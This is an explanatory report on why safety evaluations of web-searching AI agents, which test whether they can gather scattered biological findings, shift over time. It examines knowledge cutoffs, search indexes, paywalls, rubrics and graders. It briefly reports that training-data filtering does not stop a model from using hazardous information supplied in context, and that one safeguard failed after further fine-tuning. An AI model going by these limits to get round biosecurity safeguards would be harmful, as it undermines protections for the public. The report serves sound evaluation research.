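# Why assessments of AI agents that search the biological literature change with time

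## What these assessments measure and what their results depend on

An aggregation assessment is a safety test that measures whether an AI agent can find biological information scattered across many public sources and combine it into one usable account. A single published finding may give little help to someone who means harm, but it may give more when combined with twenty others, and gathering and sorting them used to take an expert's time. The agents in these tests search the web as it stands when they run (a live search), so an unchanged agent can get different scores on the same test a few months apart.

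### What the agent does

The systems under test are typically deep research agents, which are language models that plan searches, read pages over many steps and write a sourced report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the design to three tools, one to search, one to fetch the text of a page and one to stop. A search returns a short list of hits, each with a title, an address and a snippet. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it has a pool of evidence, then uses it to write the report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that the company's commercial agent takes 5 to 30 minutes per run and backtracks when new information requires it.

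In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) had 16 language models search the live web for 100 tasks. Part of one run, which they printed, gives a harmless example of the loop of searching and reading. In it, an agent running Qwen3.7-Plus looked for conference venues in central London and sent a query about day rates for 100 people. The search tool could return at most ten titles and web addresses, and the page for a suitable venue ranked ninth. The agent opened that page, read the first 3,000 of its 10,376 characters, then searched it for "delegate" and found four matches, with room capacities in the surrounding text. If the search engine had ranked the page two places lower, the agent would not have seen it in that search.

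Inconsistent naming makes biological papers harder to find. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which presents a search tool for the life-science literature, gives the example of a gene that some papers list as TP53 while others use the protein's name, p53. A query for one name can miss a paper indexed under the other, so an agent has to try several names. It then has to reconcile papers that disagree and write a complete answer. The answer is scored with a rubric, which is a list of points that a good answer should contain. In an invented task on how one species of garden bird times its migration, the rubric has ten points spread over seven papers. An agent that finds five of the papers and reports them correctly might cover seven points and score 70%. If a review article later gathers all ten points on one page, the same agent might score 100%.

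Much of such a score can come from the search rather than the model. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports a test of GPT-5.4 on 91 harmless biology questions. The model answered 17.6% correctly from memory, 70.3% with ordinary web search and 78.9% with the literature tool. Because the model stayed the same, the differences come from what it could retrieve. Each question depends on a single paper, however, so the test measures how well the system finds information and barely measures how well it combines it. On questions that need several papers, the same team kept another model, GLM-5, constant and changed only the retrieval. Its score for how well citations supported the text rose from 67.0 to 73.8 on the biomedical questions. This effect is smaller, but both settings already had a search tool. The team was also evaluating its own product.

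### What a result decides

Developers run these tests because a release may depend on them. Before launching its deep research agent in February 2025, OpenAI tested it with and without browsing, and tested both the launch version and a research version without the added safety training. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group uses such results as indicators when it sets a risk level for each category of harm, including biological threats. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could deploy only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only models rated "high" or below. A score near the line between two levels therefore matters much more than it would in an academic comparison. OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound, since longer runs or better prompting might reveal greater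 capability.

Governments, by contrast, need the evidence to decide which systems call for oversight and how much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes two ways in which AI might raise biological risk: access to information and planning through language models, and specialised biological design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts models into risk tiers by capability, accessibility and possible consequences, and offers the tiers as a heuristic for governance, not as a validated scoring system. Whoever assigns a tier has to interpret test results that other people produced. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* warns that the meaning of those results depends on design choices that evaluators often leave implicit or under-documented. Evaluators can easily leave out one of these choices, the date on which they ran the test.

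### The five inputs to a score

It helps to write the score down as a function:

$$S = f(M, H, W_d, T, G)$$

| Input | What it comprises | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| $M$, model weights | The trained parameters of the language model | The evaluator if the weights are public, otherwise the developer |
| $H$, harness | The software around the model: prompts, tools, limits on steps, choice of search provider | The evaluator, in a purpose-built test |
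| $W_d$, web state on date $d$ | Everything the agent could reach that day: pages, search index, ranking, access rules | Publishers, search companies and site owners |
| $T$, task set with rubric | The questions and the points that count | The evaluator |
| $G$, grader | The person or model that scores answers against the rubric | The evaluator, and also the provider if the grader is a commercial model |

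The web belongs in the formula as a full input, and Liu and colleagues show why in their own notation. Simplified a little, the probability of one complete run is

$$P(\text{run}) = P_M(F \mid h_K)\prod_{k=1}^{K} P_M(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,P_W(o_k \mid a_k, s_{k-1})$$

Here $a_k$ is the agent's $k$-th step, $o_k$ is the result that step returns, $s_{k-1}$ is the state of the web just before the step, $h_k$ is the record of everything so far, and $F$ is the final report. Every step contributes one factor from the model and one from the web. An early difference can affect all later steps, because a changed $o_2$ becomes part of $h_2$, on which they all depend. The 16 models averaged between 9 and 22 searches per task, so there were many points at which a different search result could have changed the rest of the run.

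The harness is the easiest input to keep constant. Liu and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, the same five tools and the same limit of 120 steps. A score applies to a model in a particular harness, and OpenAI cautioned in its system card that the product's performance might differ from the tested figures because of final parameters and the system prompt.

A model's weights come with a reported cutoff, the date on which the developer says the training data end, though the model's knowledge of a given source may stop earlier. An evaluator who has the weights can store them and keep the model fixed, but one who uses the model through a provider's interface depends on the provider. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, that feature runs on the latest model by default, so someone who repeats a question next year gets a different $M$ unless they manually select an older model.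 The provider may also place filters in front of the model. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that when biology agents refused a task, the usual trigger was a provider's filter that acted before the agent started reasoning.

Even an unchanged model may behave differently from one run to the next. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests web agents on ten simulated websites where the same action always produces the same page, so changes to live websites cannot affect the results. The developers still could not guarantee that the closed agents from OpenAI and Anthropic would behave identically each time, because the providers' servers may introduce randomness, but they saw little variation.

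Although the evaluator controls the rubric, it can change between runs if it is generated anew each time. In *LongSearchEval*, a language model rebuilt the rubric from the question for every run, which gave 16 versions per task. The required number of answers was the same in all 16 versions for 87 of the 100 tasks, but the number of hard constraints was the same for only one task. A rubric that experts write once and store does not vary between runs.

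The remaining factor is the web state, $W$, which no evaluator controls. It includes the search index, the stored collection of pages from which a search engine draws its results. In July 2026, *EMBL AI Librarian* reported that Europe PMC, an open search engine for the life sciences, indexed 40.7 million abstracts, 11.9 million full-text articles and 1.2 million preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review). New records keep arriving. To keep $W$ fixed, an evaluator has to replace the live web with a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of documents for the agent to search. The test then measures what an agent could find in that collection, which may differ from what it could find today.

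### Reproducibility and comparability

Reproducibility and comparability are easy to confuse, but a test can have either one without the other. A test is reproducible if running the same model, harness and task set again gives the same result. Its results are comparable if a difference between two of them can be attributed to the models.

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B on the same day in March, and A scores 60 while B scores 50. Over the summer a publisher opens its archive to the public, and when the evaluator runs both models again in September, they score 72 and 62. Neither score has reproduced, but on each date both models searched the same web, with the same harness, tasks and grader, so the ten-point gap reflects a difference between the models, apart from chance. Now suppose instead that A runs on a frozen corpus collected in March and B on one collected in September. Each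 score stays the same when the evaluator repeats the run, say 60 for A and 70 for B, but nobody can tell whether B is the better model or had the better corpus.

The ten-point gap in the March and September case could have changed. If the newly opened archive had mostly been useful for queries that A sends and B does not, A would have gained more than B. A same-day comparison holds for that day's web, and applying it to another date requires an extra assumption. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists geographic location, time of execution and temporary server-side changes as factors that confound comparisons between live runs, so even same-day runs may not be fully comparable. The 1,600 runs of *LongSearchEval* took 1,037 hours of cumulative running time, so they are unlikely to have all searched the web at the same moment.

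Published error bars are little help in judging how scores change with time. GPT-6.1-Sol led GPT-6-Luna-Pro by 2.92 points in *LongSearchEval*, but the 95% interval ran from −5.67 to 11.99, so the result does not show which model is better. The interval reflects the choice of tasks, because Liu and colleagues kept a single run for each model and task. In its system card, OpenAI instead treated the tasks as fixed and resampled the model's attempts. Neither method estimates how much the score would change on a different date, so a narrow interval does not mean that next year's result will be similar.

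### Recomputing, regrading and running again

Evaluators who say they repeated a test may mean any of three things, and the live web affects these three to very different degrees.

Recomputing a score means repeating the arithmetic on the saved verdicts. Liu and colleagues call this offline re-aggregation. Anyone with their stored runs, rubrics and verdicts should get their published figures. The calculation doesn't use the web, so changes to the web can't affect it, and any difference in the figures comes from a bookkeeping error.

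Regrading means grading the saved answers again. Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the first, an evaluator reruns the grading models, and the result may change because the provider has revised a model, a prompt has changed, or the servers are not deterministic. In the second, the grader revisits the pages that the agent cited, which may have changed, moved, disappeared or started blocking automated visitors. Changes to the web affect this second version only through the cited pages, because new papers and new search rankings don't alter a saved answer.

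Scores can vary little when the same answers are graded again. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which checks each claim against the live page, five gradings of one fixed set of answers gave scores between 85.52% and 86.26%. Pages that fail to load during grading can change scores more. *LongSearchEval* puts an answer in a separate "unverifiable" class when every page it cites fails to open for reasons such as a timeout or a block. Counting all of these answers as correct would raise Gemini-3.1-Pro's score from 38.51 to 50.15, and GPT-5-Mini's only from 47.17 to 51.13. These are upper limits, because some of the unverifiable answers are surely wrong.

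Running the agent again repeats the search, so every factor in the product above can change, whether it depends on the web or on the model. Liu and colleagues set out three procedures for reproducing their results, two of them forms of regrading, but none involves rerunning the agent. They ran each model only once per task, so their data cannot show how much the results of a new run would differ. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) states that exact reproduction is impossible, because the open internet changes and language models vary even at the setting that minimises randomness. *TimeWarp* (2026) also raises the problem of uncontrollable updates to web content.

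This complicates aggregation assessments, because the safety question is what an agent can put together now, and only a new run can test that. Recomputing and regrading check whether the evaluators handled an old run properly. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging complete traces, including every tool call and its results, along with the versions of the environment. A trace will not make a new run match an old one, but it lets an evaluator compare the two and find the search where they diverged.

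## Knowledge cutoffs and what live search adds after them

Most developers publish a cutoff date for their models, and evaluators often use it to separate findings the model could have learned in training from those the agent would have to look up. If the reported cutoff is January 2025, they expect the agent to recall a paper from 2023 and to search for one from March 2025. Both expectations can be wrong, because the model may recall the 2023 paper poorly or have been trained only on an early version, and its training data may include some information from after January 2025. Once the agent can search the live web, the cutoff no longer limits what its answer can include.

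### How to measure an effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction between reported and effective cutoffs. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a given source as the date of the version of that source that best matches what the model learned. A model with a single reported cutoff can therefore have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and another for a newspaper.

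Their measurement uses perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_M(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that met a passage many times in training gives each next token a high probability, so the perplexity is low. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values in each month and averaged the rest. With $D_t$ for the versions from month $t$, the effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average:

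$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\ \overline{\mathrm{PPL}}(D_t)$$

The topics stay the same from month to month while the wording and facts change, so the low point shows which month's Wikipedia the model learned best. This dip can be shallow, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a range of likely dates.

They tried this on models whose training data were public, so they could check the answer. Three of the models had trained only on the Pile, a text collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the curve for these models dipped at March 2020, as expected. The training data for RedPajamas, a later family of models, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its curve was lowest around the middle of 2019, almost four years earlier.

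Old copies of Wikipedia articles in the training data explain the gap. The team indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text, looked for passages that closely resembled the Wikipedia articles and matched each one to the month it came from. In the RedPajamas data, over 80% of the matching documents predated 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a heavily used public archive of web pages. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, partly because other websites copy the articles and leave the copies online. The software that developers use to remove duplicates misses pairs that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. As a result, the training data hold many copies of the old versions and typically one copy of the newest, so the model learns the old ones better.

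Two of the comparisons support this account. The Pile deliberately included three copies of its March 2020 Wikipedia text. When the team tested a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, without the extra copies, the sharp dip was gone and the effective cutoff was earlier. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but the model's curve still reached its lowest point around January 2020 because its training data contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

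These models are old, and current developers may clean their data better. The problem also seems to be worse for sources that people revise. Cheng and colleagues sorted *New York Times* articles by publication date and found that the perplexity of the models they tested began to rise in early 2020, close to where the models' web data ended. Biological findings are revised, as Wikipedia articles are, and the same result may exist as a preprint, a revised preprint, a journal article and a later correction. If many sites copied the first version and few copied the correction, a model might have learned the first version much better. This is an extrapolation, because the team tested neither preprints nor journal articles.

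### Measuring it from the outside

The perplexity method doesn't need the training data, but it needs the probability that the model assigns to each token, which evaluators generally can't get for closed models. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used questions instead in *LLMLagBench*. They started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected by hand 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, or about seven per week. The method then scores the tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answers, and a changepoint algorithm looks for dates at which the average score drops abruptly, without assuming how many drops there are.

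Anthropic reported a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's output when asked was April 2024. The test results showed two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024.

| Date of the events | Mean score (0 to 2) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

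The later boundary is close to the developer's date, but the model answers noticeably worse on questions about the almost two years before it, which a single reported cutoff does not show. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added selected later material. But in their own table, eleven models from nine developers have the earlier of two boundaries in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies all changed their training at the same point. The questions may instead get harder after that month, or the web text that all the companies use may change.

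The mismatch is larger for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Its reported cutoff was July 2024, the test put the boundary in September 2023, and the model answered September 2021 when asked. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to find its cutoff.

Refusals complicate the measurement because a model can have some knowledge of a period and still refuse nearly every question about it. The models had instructions to write "I don't know" when they didn't know, and developers also train models to decline questions about events after the declared cutoff. In addition, all 1,713 questions concern events in the general news. An effective cutoff is specific to a source, so a cutoff measured on news stories is weak evidence of how far a model's knowledge of another subject, such as plant physiology, extends. An evaluator who needs the cutoff for plant physiology would have to write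 dated questions from papers in that field.

### Why the release date is the safer bound

A model's knowledge can also extend past its reported cutoff. This worries researchers who test whether language models can forecast events, because a model that already knows the outcome isn't forecasting. In their review of such tests, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue that a reported cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. Developers publish it to warn users that later information may be unreliable. The date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while the examples of user preferences that developers collect for later stages may contain newer facts.

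Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a cutoff of October 2023. Asked when the American and Chinese presidents met in 2023, it answered that there was no record of a specific meeting. After the researchers added to its instructions that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This is suggestive at best because, as they acknowledge, newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date.

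The software around a model can also add facts from after its cutoff. The system prompt of Claude.ai, the instructions Anthropic puts before each conversation, reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. In an assessment, the system prompt counts as part of the harness, but an evaluator who sees only the final answer could easily attribute such a fact to the model's weights.

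Paleka and colleagues therefore use the release date as the strict upper bound, because weights can't contain a paper that appeared after the developer stopped changing them. If a model's weights are public, anyone can verify that the file hasn't changed. Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date less reliable for models that run only on a provider's servers, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the vast majority of providers don't change a version's weights after release.

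The release date is a safer bound than the reported cutoff, but a looser one. Claude Sonnet 4 came out on 22 May 2025, about four months after its reported cutoff, and a paper from March of that year may or may not have been in its training data. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the reported cutoff, though they note that reported cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the margin may eventually cover the whole gap. If an agent correctly reports a finding first published after the model's release, it must have found it by searching or worked it out, since it cannot have recalled it from training.

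### From preprint to agent

None of these dates limits an agent with live search. We can see why by following one invented finding, a faster way to count pollen grains in honey, from the laboratory to the agent.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | A developer releases a model and makes no further changes to the weights |
| 2 February 2026 | A laboratory submits a preprint on the new counting method |
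| 4 February | The preprint server posts it |
| 10 February | An evaluator asks the agent for the fastest known method; the search provider hasn't indexed the preprint, and the agent names an older method |
| 24 February | The search provider adds the preprint to its index |
| 18 March | A bee research group describes the method on its website in everyday language, with a link |
| 14 April | The evaluator runs the same agent again; it finds the group's page, follows the link and gives the new method |

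The model, harness, question and grader are the same on both dates. The agent fails in February and succeeds in April because the web changed in between. An evaluator who stopped after the February run would have correctly recorded that the system couldn't name the method using the web as it was then, but that result would have been a poor guide to what anyone could get from the same system nine weeks later.

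A new preprint reaches a search agent after two delays. The shorter is the time from submission to posting, which bioRxiv & medRxiv (2025), the preprint servers for biology and medicine, put at about 48 hours in a promotional post on their social media feed. That figure is rounded, and individual papers may take longer. The second delay is the time until a search provider indexes the page, which preprint servers do not control and which can differ between providers. Two evaluators who run the same agent on the same day with different search providers may therefore be at different points in the table.

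A finding takes much longer to reach a model's weights than to become available through search. A developer has to collect the text, train a new model, test it and release it. Claude Sonnet 4 was released four months after its reported cutoff. In the example, search makes the pollen method available twenty days after posting, but the November model's weights will never contain it.

Search can't help with the method before the preprint appears, unless the authors have described it elsewhere. After the provider indexes the preprint, the agent still has to send a suitable query and open the right hit. The page from 18 March matters in the example because, although the preprint was in the index from 24 February, a query in everyday language might not have matched the technical wording of its title.

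### Three routes to an answer

An agent can arrive at the pollen method in three ways. The model may have learned the method from its training data and be able to state it without searching. The agent may search with the words of the question and find the answer on a page it had no reason to expect. Or it may use what the model learned in training to choose search terms. A model whose training data did not include the new method may still have learned that specialists call the study of pollen in honey melissopalynology, and which laboratories work on it. Searching with those names would probably bring up the preprint sooner than searching with the words of the question.

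This guided route is easy to overlook because the final report gives an answer with a citation in every case. The route also makes a model's knowledge from before its cutoff affect how well it finds papers published afterward. A newer model may do better on a paper that neither it nor its predecessor has seen, because it knows the field better.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to determine whether search agents discover answers or mostly confirm what they already know. It first tested models without tools on BrowseComp, a widely used set of 1,266 questions that require long browsing. With four attempts per question, the models still answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions from memory.

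Next, the team gave the agents a search tool over a fixed library of documents and removed every document that supported the correct answer. The remaining documents were all irrelevant, though some looked relevant. All six models did worse than they had without search, and their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, which had the best score from memory, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The agents evidently gave up correct answers that they would have produced from memory.

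The team also traced where the key information in each query had first appeared. When the full library was available, more than half of every model's queries used information from the model's own reasoning that it had not yet retrieved, and in later rounds the share passed 60%. Even when a search returned a document that supported the answer, the four models with reported figures used it within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

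*LiveBrowseComp* calls this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence and treats it as a failure, which seems too strong for the third finding at least. An experienced librarian also searches from prior knowledge, and a query based on a good guess is often the right one. The drop under blocked evidence also has more than one possible cause. The instructions for the test without tools told the models to commit to a best guess, while the standard search instructions told them to cross-check sources and note uncertainty. A model that abandons its guess after finding no support is arguably following the search instructions. The experiments do establish that memory contributes a large part of the scores on this kind of test, both as direct answers and as ideas for queries.

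### Questions that memory cannot answer

The same team then wrote 335 new questions intended to be impossible for models to answer from memory. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the team built the set. The facts come from six continuously updated databases covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. A model may learn about a famous event within days through late training updates, so the team kept only obscure facts. It also removed facts that might change within the 90-day window, such as a film's total earnings.

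Human writers turned these facts into multi-step questions, and separate reviewers checked them. The reviewers rejected a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if they found older pages that could replace all the recent ones. The second check matters more here because, without it, a question could look recent even though an older model could answer it from its training data.

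Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2%. With tools, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the individual models' drops range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average about 29.

The order of the models also changed. GLM 5.1 led the open-weight models on BrowseComp with 68.0 but fell to 33.9 on the other test, while DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last among them (51.4) to second (37.6). The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. This difference is modest with only 11 models, but it is in the direction one would expect if some models relied more on memory than others for their BrowseComp scores.

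To check whether the new questions were simply harder, the team had people who hadn't written any of the questions attempt both sets, working for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which is good evidence that the searching is about equally hard for a person. Recent and obscure pages may still be harder for the agents' search tool to find. All the agents used a single search provider, which *LiveBrowseComp* lists among its limitations. If that provider was slow to index some of the pages, or the agents' page reader failed on them, part of the drop in scores comes from problems retrieving the pages rather than from the agents being unable to answer from memory.

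The figures are indirect evidence for biology. None of the six databases covers biological research, and every question has one short answer that a grader can match against a reference. An aggregation assessment in biology requires an account built from many sources, and the proportion of memory to search could well be different in that setting.

### How a search question becomes a memory question

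If the developer in the pollen example releases a successor trained on data up to September 2026, the question about the fastest counting method may no longer test searching, even though the question and its answer haven't changed. The older model has to search because the February preprint containing the answer came out after that model's training cutoff. The successor may have learned the answer in training. If both models answer correctly, the evaluator may be giving the same point for two different abilities. If only the successor answers correctly, the evaluator might report that it searches better, when it may not have needed to search.

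A rough formula shows how this affects a whole test. Let $p$ be the share of questions that a model can answer from memory, and $r$ the share of the remaining questions that it answers once it can search. Then

$$S = p + (1-p)\,r$$

The results for two models in *LiveBrowseComp* show how much a total score can obscure. The figures are for BrowseComp and count a question as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. The last column is calculated by solving the formula for $r$.

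| Model | From memory ($p$) | Added by tools | Total ($S$) | Found among the rest ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 points | 73.0% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 points | 69.8% | 62% |

MiniMax M2.5 has a slightly higher total score, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did clearly better on the questions it couldn't answer from memory. The last column is only approximate because the formula assumes that searching never makes a model lose an answer it had in memory, and the experiment with blocked evidence shows that it can. The formula also counts the guided route as search, although memory helps there too.

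The same thing happens over time within one family of models. Each new version tends to have a later cutoff, so $p$ rises on any fixed set of questions even if $r$ doesn't change. A model with $p = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$ scores 60%. A successor with $p = 0.5$ and the same $r$ scores 75%, a gain of 15 points, though it is no better at searching.

That doesn't matter if the evaluator only wants to know whether the system can produce the account, since both routes count and 75% is the right figure. It does matter for predicting what the system will do with papers that don't exist yet, because only $r$ applies to those, and $r$ hasn't changed. It also matters for safeguards, because a publisher that restricts access to a page can stop an agent from retrieving it but can't remove the content from weights that already contain it.

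Questions that models cannot answer from memory become answerable that way as newer models are trained. The 90-day window in *LiveBrowseComp* ends when the team built the set, in the first half of 2026, so a model trained a year later could know many of the answers. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) addresses this by making questions easier to replace. Its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions come from an automated system in which one agent writes questions from the live web, another discards facts that are unreliable or too widely covered, and a third looks for shortcuts in the reasoning. The same system can replace overexposed questions with ones based on newer facts. However, later models then face different questions from earlier ones. If the old questions are kept instead, their rubrics may go out of date.

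### What happens when the training data leave biology out

Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. For an aggregation assessment, this gap works much like a knowledge cutoff, because the model lacks the information but the agent may be able to look it up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection the gap gives.

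Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from the full dataset, and the others from versions that omitted documents on biology with possible harmful uses. The filtered models did much worse on these topics but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones. To see what the filtered models could do when given the missing information, the researchers built a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They told a language model to write questions that an expert should be able to answer without the abstract, that a non-expert should find hard without help, and that anyone should find trivial with the abstract.

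The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer from memory, but they did well when the prompt included the abstract, as the unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering can't stop a model from using information in its context, such as results from a search tool. A different safeguard, which changes how a trained model processes text on these topics, lowered the scores even with the abstract present, but it stopped working once the testers also trained the model further on such text.

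The test covers only the last step of retrieval. The researchers gave the models the right passage, so the models did no searching, and each question needed only one abstract. The models were also small by current standards and had no training as assistants or agents. Reading an answer out of one passage is far easier than finding and reconciling twenty papers, so good results here suggest that filtering doesn't impair a model's reading, but not that a filtered model could complete an aggregation task.

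O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a model probably adds little in such cases, since a person with the same search tool could find the page directly. This argument is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but weaker when the information is spread over many papers and has to be gathered and combined, which is what an aggregation assessment is designed to measure.

Filtering training data may still hinder an agent on the guided route. If more than half of a typical agent's queries start from information the model learned in training, a model trained without a field's vocabulary should send worse queries and miss papers that an unfiltered model would find. To test this directly, researchers could remove a harmless subject from one model's training data, give that model and its unfiltered counterpart the same search tool over the same documents, and count how many of the relevant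 papers each one opens.

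## Changes in search indexes, rankings and paywalls

Knowing a field's vocabulary helps an agent write a good query, but the query is wasted if the search provider hasn't indexed the right paper, ranks it too low or returns a link that won't open. A relevant page contributes to an answer only if it gets through four steps, each of which depends on the ones before it:

$$P(\text{page used}) = P(\text{indexed}) \cdot P(\text{shown}) \cdot P(\text{opens}) \cdot P(\text{read correctly})$$

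The model largely determines the last factor and, through its queries, part of the second. Search companies, publishers and site owners determine the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the four factors are 0.95, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The agent then uses the page 48% of the time. If the publisher removes a paywall and the third factor rises to 0.9, the agent uses the page 62% of the time with the same model. Duplicates soften these effects. If two pages carry the same finding and the agent has an independent 48% chance of using each, it gets the finding 73% of the time.

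| Change | Usual effect on the score | When it differs |
|---|---|---|
| New pages enter the index | Up | Down, if the question concerns an earlier date or the new pages push useful ones off the list |
| Pages disappear, move or change | Down | None, if copies remain elsewhere; up, if the lost page was misleading |
| The ranking changes | Up or down | |
| A search service closes | Up or down, on every task at once | |
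| A site blocks automated visitors | Down | None, if another site has the same content |
| A paywall goes up | Down | None, if the abstract contains the needed point |
| A paywall comes down | Up | None, if an open copy already existed |

### Pages that arrive, change or disappear

New pages mostly help, but they can hurt when a question concerns an earlier date. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of deep research agents on everyday and professional tasks, agents sometimes used current web data even though the query set an earlier cutoff, so their figures were right for the day of the run but wrong for the period in question. This was particularly noticeable with the model Hy4 Preview. An agent asked how many nesting sites of a bird were known in 2024 can go wrong by using any later count, and more such counts are published each year.

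Even the record of older papers changes. *MEDLINE search retrieval issues* tracked a set of queries over time on five platforms that all search MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical journal articles. Queries limited to a past range of publication dates kept returning new records years after the range had ended. This is partly because journals now put many articles online before assigning them to an issue, so one article can have several publication dates. Results also differed between platforms, because the platforms define their search fields differently and load updates at different times. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a search of "the literature up to 2023" will return the same list next year.

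Studies of dead links indicate how quickly web pages cited in scientific papers disappear or change. In *Scholarly Context Not Found*, Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) examined over one million references to web pages in science, technology and medicine articles from 1997 to 2012. They found that one article in five had "reference rot", meaning that a link no longer worked or the page behind it had changed. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) used the same dataset to check whether the text of the linked pages had changed, and found that it had for three out of four references. The two figures are compatible because the first counts articles and the second counts references.

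These numbers cover references to project websites, wikis, blogs and similar pages, not journal articles, so they don't show how quickly scientific findings vanish. Publishers have strong reasons to keep journal articles at a stable address. The more an aggregation assessment's rubric depends on the less stable pages, such as a laboratory's own description of a method, the more this decay can affect it. Some failures are also temporary, so a single visit is a poor test of whether a page is gone. For that reason, Ducut, Liu and Fontelo (2008), in *An update on Uniform Resource Locator (URL) decay in MEDLINE abstracts*, visited each of 10,208 addresses once a day, at random times, for 30 days, whereas an agent normally tries once or twice before moving on.

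A page can also become harder to use while its content stays the same. *TimeWarp* recreated an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, from different eras of the web, and kept the underlying data and the 231 goals the same. Some of the old designs put the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one may add pop-up advertisements. Agents that navigate using screenshots were vulnerable to such changes. Agents that work from the page's text became brittle after further training on a single design. A deep research agent that only fetches text probably avoids many of these problems, but one that has to operate a journal's search form does not.

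### One set of answers, graded three times

None of these studies measures the effect on an agent's score. The most direct measurement of that effect is in *EverydayBench*, which consists of 77 tasks from everyday life and work, such as finding a studio to rent within a budget. Agents may recommend anything that meets criteria people set in advance. A grading model opens the pages the agent cited and checks its claims against their content at the time of grading.

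The team saved one set of answers to all 77 tasks and graded it three times. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, a total drop of 7.56 points. Other repeated gradings of a fixed set of answers differed by less than a point, so the grader's inconsistency is too small to explain the drop.

Of the terms in the formula for $S$, only the web available to the grader had changed. The model, the harness, the tasks and the agent's own searches stayed the same, so the agent didn't get any worse at the tasks. But the experiment can't separate the effect of facts that changed from that of pages that stopped loading. *EverydayBench* records an inaccessible page as unverified, not as a false claim, but the grader still takes these findings into account when it scores the answer, so both could have contributed.

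The decline slowed from about 0.3 points a day over the first 20 days to about 0.16 over the next ten, as would be expected if the most volatile facts, such as prices and vacancies, go out of date first. But three gradings are too few to establish a curve, and projecting the decline to six months would be guesswork.

The team ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each run promptly. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the order of the agents by average score was the same both times. This makes sense because the agents search for current information each time they run. Results on individual tasks were less stable. Of 342 comparisons between two agents on a single task, 299 had the same result on both dates, and about one in eight did not.

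This gives some reassurance about comparisons made a month apart, but all three agents used the same harness, OpenAI's Codex, and, more importantly, the tasks let an agent adapt. If one studio has been let, the agent can recommend another and still get full marks. An aggregation assessment usually has a rubric of particular findings, and an agent that can't reach one of them can't offer a substitute. New papers can also raise scores on an aggregation assessment over time, which has no obvious counterpart in flat-hunting.

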